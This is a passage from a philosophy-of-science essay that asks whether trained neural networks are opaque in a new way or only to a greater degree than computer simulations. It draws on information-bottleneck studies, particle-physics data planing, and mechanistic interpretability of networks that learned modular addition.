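The patterns stood for points on a sphere, and a mathematical rule gave each one a label of 0 or 1. To calculate the information, the researchers divided the output range of the hidden units, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals and counted how often each combination of intervals occurred. They did this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

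Training seemed to have two phases. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the labels. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the inputs, which the researchers called compression. Once the error is small, updates calculated from small samples of the data are mostly random, and the researchers thought this randomness causes compression by erasing details of the input that don't matter for the label. They also believed compression largely explains why deep networks do well on new data.

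Boge stresses that the inputs could have stood for almost anything. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same phases with a quite different labelling rule. The amount of data did matter, because compression also destroyed information about the labels when the networks trained on only 5 percent of the patterns. But the researchers did not need to know which features the networks had learned.

In any case, they could not have used their measure to identify what a layer had learned, as a small example shows. Suppose the inputs are cards, either red or blue and either round or square, with all four combinations equally common. The label is 1 only for red round cards. A layer that records just the colour carries 1 bit about the card and 0.31 bits about the label, and so does a layer that records just the shape. Someone who knew only these values could not say which layer had learned colour and which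 had learned shape. The example supports Boge's claim better than the two phases do.

### Does it matter that the two phases are not general?

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced the units with ones that follow the "max" rule of the spring network, the compression disappeared from those layers.

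They attribute this to growing weights, which push a unit with limited output towards −1 or 1. Most of its outputs then fall into the two outermost intervals, which together carry about 1 bit. Under the "max" rule the outputs have no upper limit, so the measured information keeps rising. The researchers use the intervals to calculate the information, but they are not part of the network. Without them, or some added noise, the information would generally be infinite, because a continuous output can preserve every detail of the input.

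Saxe and colleagues also used all the examples in every update, which removed the randomness, and networks with limited outputs still compressed. Some networks compressed and did badly on new data, and others did well without compressing.

Later work has not settled the matter. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used improved estimates and found that compression does not require units with a limited output range. The amount of compression varied a lot with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by studying networks whose units have a finite number of possible outputs. In the version with a limited output range, the last hidden layer showed fitting and compression phases. *Information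 Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the evidence as inconclusive, even on whether compression occurs, and many earlier analyses as unreliable.

Boge knew about the criticism by Saxe and colleagues and said it made no difference to his argument. That seems half right. A study that gets the learning process wrong doesn't reduce how-opacity, whatever variables it uses. But the criticism itself improves our understanding of the process by varying the function that the units apply, which is a variable of the method. Boge could use the criticism as his example instead.

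Another experiment in the same paper supports his view less well. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on 100 inputs, of which 30 were relevant to the task and 70 were noise. The total information about the inputs showed no compression, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs did eventually fall while the network was fitting the relevant ones. The researchers could see this only because they had sorted the inputs by relevance, so they used a fact about what there was to learn to explain how the network learned it. The criterion allows for such mixed studies, but a detailed account of how a network learns may often need facts of this kind.

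### Removing one quantity at a time

Boge turns to particle physics again to discuss what-opacity. In *What is the Machine Learning?* (2017), Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek asked which physical quantities allow a network to separate signal from background. They used a weighting method from *Jet-Images* (2015) and called it data planing, after the woodworker's tool.

1. Choose a quantity, such as the mass that physicists reconstruct from two particles.
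2. Count how many signal events fall into each range of that quantity, and do the same for the background.
3. Give each event a weight equal to one divided by the count in its range, up to a constant.
4. Train a new network on the weighted events and see how far its score drops.
5. If it still beats guessing, choose a further quantity and repeat.

Suppose 100 signal events fall into three mass ranges as 10, 80 and 10, and 100 background events as 50, 30 and 20. Before the weighting, an event in the middle range is more likely to be signal. The weighting divides each event by the number of events of its type in the same range, so in the middle range a signal event counts for 1/80 and a background event for 1/30. Both types then have a total weight of 1 in every range, and mass alone no longer helps to tell them apart.

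Chang and colleagues applied this to simulated collisions that produce an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. The pair came from a hypothetical heavy particle with a mass of 1,000 GeV in the signal and from a photon in the background. The networks received the energies and momenta of the electron and positron.

The team considered two versions of the heavy particle. Electrons and other matter particles come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which differ in how their spin relates to their motion. In the symmetric case, the heavy particle interacts equally with both forms, as a photon does, so theory predicts that only the mass distinguishes signal from background. In the asymmetric case, it interacts only with the left-handed form, and this also changes the directions in which the electron and positron tend to fly.

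The table gives the scores of a linear network, one with no hidden layers. As before, 0.5 means guessing.

| Training data | Symmetric case | Asymmetric case |
|---|---|---|
| Original events | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| Mass removed | 0.506 | 0.627 |
| Mass and rapidity difference removed | not tested | 0.524 |

In the symmetric case, the score of a deep network with three hidden layers fell from 0.989 to 0.494. Removing the mass therefore removed everything either network could use.

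In the asymmetric case, removing the mass still left something the networks could use. The researchers noticed that in the weighted events the electron usually had a larger absolute rapidity than the positron. (Rapidity measures how strongly a particle's motion points along the beam.) The difference between the two absolute rapidities had a correlation of 0.90 with the linear network's output. When the team removed this difference together with the mass, the linear network scored 0.524 and the deep one 0.532. What remained could be physics or counting noise.

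Boge points out that nobody had to know how the networks changed during training to get this result. But the study does not use only variables of the task. Chang and colleagues compared linear with deep networks throughout, because a gap between their scores indicates that the remaining information is a nonlinear function of the inputs, and the number of layers is surely a variable of the method. Still, Boge could leave the comparison out, since the deep network's scores in the symmetric case are enough to identify the mass.

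A more serious limit of planing is that it measures only indirectly what the original network relied on. Each score comes from a new network trained on altered data, and the researchers assume that a deep enough network will use all the information available. The score therefore measures what a good learner can get from the data. In *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019), removing the mass of a jet also removed the usefulness of another input variable that was correlated with it, so a drop in the score may be due to the chosen quantity or to something that varies with it.

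### Two kinds of opacity or two questions?

Even if both studies were perfectly clean, disjoint variables might not show what Boge needs. The physics of gases, which he doesn't discuss, seems to be a counterexample. Physicists can study a gas's temperature and pressure without mentioning molecules, or study the motion of its molecules without mentioning temperature, so the two sets of variables are disjoint. But the average energy of the molecules' motion fixes the temperature of a simple gas, so someone who knew how every molecule moved could calculate the temperature.

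Boge could answer that his criterion requires two different features, and that temperature and molecular motion are not different features of the gas. But then one has to know whether two features are different before applying the criterion, and whether how-opacity and what-opacity are different was the original question.

A trained network is like the gas in one respect. The starting weights, the data and the sequence of updates together fix the final weights, and so they fix how the network responds to any input. Yet a person with a complete record of the training may still be unable to tell what the network learned. For example, we couldn't tell from the single update of the spring network whether the network was starting to track friction. So the independence that Boge can defend is relative to what people can work out. That may be enough for Boge, since Humphreys defined opacity relative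 to an agent.

It also matters what people understand about how a network learned. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that beginners often program the training procedure themselves. But this general knowledge does not reveal which features a network has learned, much as knowing how memory works does not reveal what a particular person remembers.

Understanding how one particular network learned from its own data is different from understanding how networks learn in general. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* reports a case in which an invisible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Any explanation of how that network acquired its function would have to mention that image. The paper also states that a better understanding of learning would "most likely" help researchers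 understand the trained function, since training produces it directly. I find this plausible, and it suggests that the two kinds of opacity are less independent for a single network than for networks in general.

### Would a simulation pass the same test?

Boge does not apply his criterion to simulations, but it can be tried on the simple spring program. After one full swing, the real mass returns to 0.45 metres. The program, with its step of 0.1 seconds, puts it at about 0.86 metres because the crude rule adds energy to the motion. A numerical analyst can study this error by changing the step size or the rule. The analysis would be the same if the equation described a chemical concentration, just as the information measure did not depend on what the patterns stood for.

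A physicist might ask instead how much friction matters. Without friction, the real mass would return to 1 metre, so friction reduces the swing by 55 percent. If the physicist deletes the friction term from the program but keeps the crude rule, the simulated mass swings back to about 1.87 metres. In the original run, which included friction, it reached 0.86 metres, or 54 percent less. The physicist gets nearly the right answer about friction without correcting the numerical error, or even knowing about it.

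The step size and the friction are different variables that refer to different features of the process, so the simulation passes the test. At most, the criterion shows that what-opacity differs from how-opacity. It cannot show that simulations have only one dimension of opacity, and some philosophers already describe simulation opacity more broadly. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* uses a notion of it that covers modellers' uncertainty about why a simulation works, whether or not the number of steps causes that uncertainty.

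Boge can still point out that a simulation's makers have a list of candidates. Friction was a term in the program, but Chang and colleagues had to recognise the rapidity difference themselves.

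## What exactly is unknown about a trained network?

Boge says that scientists often do not know what a network has learned. "What a network has learned" can mean at least three things: the function (which output the network gives for each possible input), the procedure by which it calculates that output, or the feature of the world that it tracks, such as the mass of a particle. Someone can know one of these without knowing the others, and philosophers who call networks opaque do not all have the same one in mind.

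### Two networks for "exclusive or"

The rule "exclusive or" gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data are the four possible pairs of zeros and ones, with the right answers. Two different networks fit these data perfectly. Each has two hidden units that follow the "max" rule of the spring network.

Network A: y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

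Network B: y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

| x₁ | x₂ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The networks agree on all the training data, but for the input (0.5, 0.5) network A gives 1 and network B gives 0. They disagree everywhere inside the square whose corners are the four training inputs, and agree only along its edges. So the training data don't necessarily determine which function a network has learned. Researchers can learn more by running the network on other inputs, but a network with 21 input variables, like those in Boge's particle-physics example, has far too many possible combinations of values to try them all.

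If the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, A and B compute the same function, and we know which one, but they compute it differently. Network A adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are 1. Network B subtracts each input from the other and keeps the positive difference, if there is one. Nobody could tell from the outputs which network produced them.

It is not always obvious whether two procedures are different. Consider a third network:

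Network C: y = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) + 2 · max(0, x₂ − x₁)

C gives the same output as B for every pair of positive numbers. It calculates x₁ − x₂ and corrects any negative result. One could call this a new procedure, or just another way of finding the distance between two numbers.

Someone who knows both the function and the procedure may still not know what the network tracks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ record whether a plant carries each of two genes, and the output predicts whether the plant will be stunted. A botanist who has worked through network B knows that it checks whether the plant carries exactly one of the genes. She doesn't know whether carrying only one stunts plants, or whether the plants with only one all happened to grow in the same dark greenhouse. She would have to study the plants to find out, because the network's parameters don't contain the answer.

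### Which of these do philosophers mean?

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He distinguishes this from training-opacity, the inability to say how the training data led to the parameters. He considers only what happens inside networks, not how they model their data, so his inference-opacity is mainly ignorance of the procedure.

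Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also takes the procedure to be what is unknown. Using Creel's kinds of transparency, he says that it is impossible to identify the high-level rules by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs. He also says that networks lack structural transparency, although he agrees that anyone can inspect their mathematics. These claims can both hold, because someone who does not know the algorithm cannot know how the code carries it out.

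Duede then asks whether the parts of a network stand for anything in the target. The inputs and outputs do, because researchers take them to be, say, a height in centimetres or a weight in kilograms. He finds no good reason to believe that the hidden units and connection weights generally do. He therefore compares networks to highly idealised models such as lattice gas automata, which physicists have used to study flowing liquids and gases. These models represent a fluid as points on a two-dimensional grid that change in discrete steps. They can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but it would be a mistake to infer the make-up of real fluids from the individual points. The comparison is awkward for the view that deep learning creates a new kind of opacity, because a lattice gas is a computer simulation. Still, its makers wrote its rules and can state them, which Duede thinks nobody can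 do for a trained network.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks that ignorance of the procedure often doesn't matter. Her example is the factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. To find the factorial of 4, one program can start at 1 and multiply by 2, then 3, then 4. Another can break the problem down first, treating the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, which is 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on down to 1, and only then multiply. Both programs compute the same function. If a climate model needs a factorial, the modeller can explain the climate without knowing which program supplied it.

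Sullivan is more concerned about link uncertainty, which she defines as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and its target. An image classifier that separates wolves from dogs may be responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A researcher who wants to learn about wolves needs evidence that the classifier depends on features of the animals.

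Link uncertainty concerns the feature of the world and isn't specific to networks. Anyone can follow every move in Schelling's model of segregation, but according to Sullivan, many years passed before researchers tested whether the preferences in the model help cause segregation in real cities, and even then the evidence was limited. A completely transparent simulation can therefore have high link uncertainty. If not knowing "what was learned" meant only link uncertainty, the view that deep learning creates a new kind of opacity would be wrong.

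For Boge, the unknowns are instead the features of the data on which a network's success depends. For networks A and B, with inputs of 0 and 1, this feature is whether the inputs differ. Because it is the same for both, a researcher could identify it without knowing which procedure each network uses. Chang and colleagues did roughly this when they removed the mass from their particle data and found that the networks stopped working. A feature of the data also need not be a cause in the world, as the botanist's problem with the greenhouse shows.

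Philosophers who adopt Boge's terms do not always use them this way. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim builds on Boge's distinction to argue that many methods for explaining networks leave "learned representational structure substantially unresolved". The quoted phrase sounds more like a description of an unknown inside the network than of a property of the data. The difference matters for the comparison with simulations because their makers usually know the procedure but can be as unsure as anyone about how it relates to the world.

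### A network that learned to add

Duede's claim that nobody can identify a network's high-level rules is stronger than the evidence supports. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113 and worked out in detail how it does so. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

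The network was a transformer, the type that language models use, with a single layer. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but had not learned to add, since it did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

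The researchers knew which function the trained network computed, because they had chosen it themselves and could check every pair of inputs. But they did not know how the network computed it. After studying the weights, they described the following procedure.

1. Turn each number into an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and record the sine and cosine of the angle.
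2. Combine these to get the sine and cosine for the sum, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Repeat this for several values of k, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

Angles reproduce the return to 0 because a full turn ends where it began. This network mainly used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called key frequencies. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round the circle, so adding 8 moves it 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started. An answer that is 8 too high therefore scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores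 −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.40, against 5 for the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. The activity of the units rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. The weights that turn the hidden units' activity into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. Most single units closely followed a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed only the other 95 percent, it did slightly better than the intact network. The removal experiment is the most persuasive evidence, because the weights could contain a pattern that the network doesn't use.

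The study also tracked how the procedure developed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, says that the part of the network that adds grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Training later removed the parts that had memorised individual answers. So for a while the network contained two ways of answering, and its accuracy barely reflected the change.

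So experts can sometimes discover the rules of a trained network, but the conditions here were very favourable. The network was small, its task was exact, and the researchers recognised what they found because they already knew the mathematics of sines and cosines. Nobody used the network to study anything outside arithmetic, so there was no further question about the world to answer.

### Do different training runs reach different procedures?

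Networks that learn addition do not all learn the same procedure, so researchers cannot work it out for one network and assume it holds for the rest. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59, varying the width of the network and the strength of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from its different inputs. They reported that small changes in these settings or in the starting weights could lead to quite different procedures, even with the same training data.

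They called the procedure of adding angles the Clock. Other networks seemed to use a different procedure, called the Pizza, which also places the two numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 and the midpoint between 1 and 5 both lie on the line from 9 to 3. Both pairs add up to 6, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 6 or 18 is on the same line, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock.

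The two procedures predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The additional factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, so a single circle works poorly for those pairs. The network compensated by using several circles. It answered 32.8 percent of the pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers left the procedures used by the rest for later study.

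McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed the contrast between Clock and Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of one abstract procedure, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a similar way, each frequency in the network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the groups. The calculation for 113 fits this description because an answer that is 8 too high is close to the right one at frequency 14 but far from it at frequency 35.

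Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a supposed Clock and a Pizza. In both, the combined activity of the units with the same frequency formed nearly the same flat disc, the pattern expected from a Pizza. They found a different shape, a torus, in networks that received the two numbers side by side, but they treat the disc as a projection of it.

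If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were correct about the circles and frequencies, but their account of how the network combines the two numbers needs correcting. Almost three years after that study, experts who could read every weight of a one-layer network, and who knew exactly which function it computed, still disagreed about its procedure. They disagreed partly about facts, such as whether any network multiplies sines and cosines as the Clock requires, and partly about how much two calculations can differ and still count as the same procedure, as with networks B and C.

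Evidence from other tasks doesn't depend on this dispute. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to read a sequence of zeros and ones and say whether the number of ones so far was odd, which extends "exclusive or" to longer sequences. All 30 reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of some hidden units with their activity on another sequence. The smallest set they found that made the output follow the other sequence more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models that differed only in their random starting point also differed in how many components carried the answer to a simple grammatical task.

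These counts show that the networks have different internal organisation, but two units might still carry out the same procedure as three. He and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for any network with feedback there is one without feedback that has the same input–output behaviour at a chosen delay. An experiment that only sets the inputs and reads the outputs at that delay therefore cannot distinguish them.

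In larger models it is even harder to say what counts as one procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searching for the responsible components with different inputs can return different sets that do the same job. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds evidence that, conversely, a model may use different mechanisms for two examples of the same task, which the usual methods can merge into one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-10 mechanism to add numbers, count months and count weekdays. Researchers therefore cannot assume that each task or set of components corresponds to one procedure.

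### Which properties make a network opaque?

Søgaard asks which properties of deep networks are enough to make a model opaque. He takes a simple model that people understand, adds one property of deep networks, and considers whether the model becomes opaque. His starting points are small decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine a separate probability for each input.

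| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values vary smoothly) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (outputs are not simple weighted sums) | No | No |
| Instrumentality (parameters have no defined meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (training uses small batches in sequence) | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

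Søgaard illustrates the effect of size with a hypothetical naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews. For a short review, the explanation might be that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. For a long enough review, the explanation includes more words than anyone can keep in mind. But each parameter is easy to calculate from the training data, because it depends on how often a word appears in each type of review. A large classifier is therefore inference-opaque but not training-opaque.

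Continuity and nonlinearity do not seem to be enough, because small naive Bayes classifiers are continuous, small decision trees are nonlinear, and people understand both. One of his trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. This is "exclusive or" again, and it is easy to follow.

Incrementality causes training-opacity because the order of the examples can affect the final parameters. Even a two-parameter network may have gone through millions of updates in an order nobody recorded. But the order doesn't affect how hard the finished network is to understand. Søgaard points out that someone could, with enormous luck, draw the same parameters at random without any training, and the result would be just as inference-opaque. This supports Boge's distinction between how a network learned and what it learned.

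His verdict on instrumentality more directly challenges Boge, whose argument relies on parameters without content. Søgaard compares hidden units to variables that scientists introduce as shorthand for a combination of others, and says people can handle such variables if the combinations are small. Network A supports him, since one can work out what it does in a few minutes even though nobody assigned a meaning to its weights. Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, and says he has found no counterexample in the literature.

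However, a property that is not enough by itself may still matter in a large model. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 200,000 parameters. A naive Bayes classifier with as many parameters would also be inference-opaque on Søgaard's definition. Its user could still look up how strongly any word counts towards a positive review, but would lack an overview of the model. Nanda and colleagues at first lacked both an overview and an interpretation of the individual weights. Søgaard's test classifies models as opaque or not without identifying what people don't know about them, so it can miss this difference.

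He anticipates the objection that the properties might matter in combination, and replies that several other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental. One is the online random forest, which combines many decision trees and updates them as new data arrive. Small forests of this kind are easy to understand, so instrumentality and incrementality together are not enough to make a model inference-opaque. This doesn't settle whether instrumentality changes what is unknown once a model is large.

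Søgaard's stronger objection is to Boge's claim that what-opacity sets deep neural networks (DNNs) apart. Researchers commonly attribute inference-opacity to other methods too, such as kernel support vector machines, which classify a case by its similarity to selected training examples, and stacked ensembles, which feed the outputs of several models into another model. So if what-opacity is unique to DNNs, it must differ from inference-opacity in a way Boge has not made clear. Søgaard concludes that "Nothing about the DNN model opacity is unique to DNNs".

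Boge could answer that inference-opacity concerns the procedure, while what-opacity concerns the features of the data. But other trained models can also depend on unspecified features. The boosted decision trees in the experiment by Baldi and colleagues are an ensemble, and an automatic method chose their questions. The deep network evidently extracted more from the raw measurements than the trees did, but that is no reason to think physicists knew which features the trees relied on. It seems more defensible to attribute what-opacity to trained models in general, though deep networks may have more of it. This is compatible with the new-kind view, because neither support vector machines nor ensembles are simulations.

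## Is training just another long calculation with known rules?

The best argument for the degree view starts from the fact that computers train deep networks by following written rules. They train support vector machines and ensembles in the same way, though these are not simulations.

A training run starts with random weights and repeatedly applies an update rule, using fixed data. A storm simulation starts with the state of the atmosphere and repeatedly applies equations for air, heat and moisture. Both are long calculations in which the starting state, the rules and the fixed conditions determine every later state, including the finished network or the storm on the fifth day. Even the random numbers in training usually come from a formula, so researchers who save its starting value can repeat the run, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

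This comparison challenges Boge's premise that training makes a network depend on features nobody specified. A weather program can produce a hurricane with a calm eye through many small steps, even though no line of its code mentions one. So a calculation doesn't become opaque in a new way just because its result contains something its makers didn't put there.

But meteorologists can find the hurricane in the simulation, because every number in the simulated atmosphere is a pressure, a temperature or a wind speed at a certain place. They can map those numbers and see the eye. Researchers cannot draw such a map from a network's weights, because nobody assigned the weights a meaning. Defenders of the degree view have to show that this difference only makes the trained network slower to interpret.

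### Opaque to whom, and for how long?

In *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, Boge and Grünke start from the same similarity. They call a procedure algorithmically transparent if its code fixes how to get from each step to the next and anyone with access can review the code. Simulations and networks both meet this condition, yet people find both opaque. To explain how that is possible, they rewrite Humphreys's two definitions of opacity in logical notation. Ordinary opacity means that an agent lacks some relevant piece of information at a given time. Essential opacity means that, given its nature, the agent lacks some relevant piece at every time. They add fundamental opacity, in which every agent, whatever its nature, lacks some relevant piece at every time.

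The missing piece may differ from one time or agent to another. Boge and Grünke also replace Humphreys's "impossible to know" with "never knows", reasoning that what is impossible never happens. But something that never happens may still be possible, so on their wording a ten-line program that a person never bothers to read would be essentially opaque to that person. This barely weakens their argument, because they decide the important cases by asking what an idealised agent could find out.

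Boge and Grünke call ordinary and essential opacity contingent because both depend on the agent. They are not sure that fundamental opacity exists. Their possible example comes from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment can reveal.

Their test for fundamental opacity is whether a modest version of Laplace's demon could follow the process. This demon knows a program's starting conditions, calculates vastly faster than any human and can trace errors to the hardware or software. It could follow every step of the simulation software for ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, even though that software has about a million lines of code. It could also repeat every update of a network's training, given the data and the starting weights. Neither process is fundamentally opaque, so the degree view is right in this respect.

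### Does it matter that the network tunes itself?

Boge and Grünke still think that the two opacities have different causes. Large simulations are opaque because they are complex. Complexity also contributes to the opacity of networks, where information can take about a trillion paths through five hidden layers of 300 units each. But Boge and Grünke think that networks have a further opacity, "induced by the method". They trace it to the quasi-autonomy of training, in which the network adjusts its own parameters without the final weights showing how.

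A training run is about as autonomous as a run of a weather simulation, since nobody guides either from one step to the next. Weather modellers intervene between runs, when they change a parameter and try again. Researchers who train networks do the same with the number of layers or the step size, as Boge and Grünke acknowledge in a footnote.

Modellers can also let a computer tune a simulation. Suppose someone doesn't know the friction in the spring program and uses the update rule to find it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the data come from the program itself, run with the friction at 0.5. When the mass passes the middle at 1 metre per second, its velocity 0.1 seconds later is 0.95. With a first guess of 0.3 for the friction, the program gives 0.97, so the loss is (0.97 − 0.95)² = 0.0004. The gradient is 2 × 0.02 × (−0.1) = −0.004, and with a step size of 10 the friction moves from 0.30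 to 0.34. After 20 updates it is 0.498. No one guided the search, but we know that 0.498 is a friction because the number stood for friction before the tuning began.

The fact that the final weights don't show their training history is not a strong reason either. Researchers can save the weights during training and study how they changed. The final state of a simulation can also reveal just as little about its past. For example, once a simulated cup of coffee has cooled to room temperature, its final state doesn't show how hot it was.

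Boge and Grünke give a better reason elsewhere in their paper. Physicists test a simulation to find out whether the program implements the physical model they intended. They have no intended model to compare a network with, so they can test only whether it gives good answers. This difference is real, but it concerns what the result contains and would remain even if a person had made every update by hand.

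Boge and Grünke end up close to the view that the difference is one of degree. They regard the opacity of learning as one more case of not fully knowing how an instrument works. Physicists often have to investigate their own instruments. After ATLAS installed a new detector layer, for example, physicists used particle collisions to map the material in it, down to small capacitors.

### More opaque or less

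The degree view also requires opacity to come in degrees, though Humphreys's definition seems to make it all or nothing. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024) that the definition allows for degrees. Knowledge of a process may differ between people and change over time, and a person may know more about one process than another. Essential opacity then sets a lower limit, because an agent can reduce the opacity of a process only as far as the agent's nature allows.

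San Pedro's example is a pendulum, whose equation of motion is

θ″ = −(g/L) · sin θ

where θ is the angle from the vertical, θ″ its acceleration, g the strength of gravity and L the pendulum's length. For large swings, researchers normally solve this step by step on a computer. For small swings, they can replace sin θ with θ. At 10 degrees, or 0.1745 radians, the sine is 0.1736, while at 60 degrees, or 1.047 radians, it is only 0.866. The simplified equation has a short solution, where θ₀ is the angle at release:

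θ(t) = θ₀ · cos(√(g/L) · t)

Expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into one a person can survey. San Pedro concedes that the opacity may only have moved into the expert's judgement about when the shortcut is safe. The shortcut can also make the model less accurate. A pendulum that swings out to 60 degrees takes about 7 percent longer per swing than the formula predicts.

San Pedro does not discuss networks, but a similar shortcut works on them. For small changes around a given input, a network's output is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. The trained spring network then shrinks from nine parameters to a constant and two multipliers, about 0.980 for position and 0.097 for velocity. This removes most of the calculation. But g and L in the short pendulum formula still stand for gravity and length, while someone has to work out how 0.097 relates to the spring. Two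 processes can therefore be equally opaque, in that people know equally little about them, even though what people don't know is different. That opacity comes in degrees is compatible with the degree view but doesn't establish it.

### Training as a complex system

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, by Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl, gives the most detailed account of why training is hard to understand. Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical description of how a system's state changes over time. The state is the list of all the weights, the update rule determines the next state, and the training data are the environment. They argue that training, described this way, has the properties that make many natural systems hard to understand.

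One is sensitivity to the starting state. Biologists have used the following rule to model how a population changes from one generation to the next:

new x = 4 · old x · (1 − old x)

After ten generations, x is 0.530 if it starts at 0.51 and 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. In training, according to Stein and Raidl, the exact starting weights matter less than the distribution researchers draw them from. They cite one experiment in which two distributions of the same type led to error rates that differed by up to 12 percent, and another in which a network learned its task with one distribution but not with a second.

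In an extreme case, all nine parameters of the spring network start at zero. Both hidden units then output zero, and the gradient is zero for every parameter except the final offset. However long it trains, the network makes the same prediction for every input. Setting every parameter to zero is hardly a small change in the starting state, though, and Stein and Raidl admit that their claim depends on what counts as small.

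Training also involves feedback. The gradient determines how each weight changes, but it depends on all the weights, so every update alters the next gradient. In the first update of the spring network, the gradient for the first output weight was −0.60. After the update, the gradient for that weight on the same example was −0.40. It would have been −0.57 if the other parameters had not changed too. Predator and prey populations affect each other in a similar way. Feedback often prevents scientists from deriving a formula for how the smallest parts of a natural system will develop, so they simulate the system instead. Machine-learning researchers also struggle to find a useful theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop, but they can run the training and observe it. Their general claims then rest on statistics from experiments, and other researchers have failed to reproduce some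 of the results.

Finally, training is sensitive to its environment, as natural systems often are. Some ants, for example, forage all day in mild weather but pause at midday when it is hot. In an experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers taught a network to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles, starting with simple cases such as squares and circles. The timing of the switch to harder shapes affected how well the network did on new images. Stein and Raidl think this sensitivity might make it harder to find explanations that hold for many training runs, but they know of no study that has tested this.

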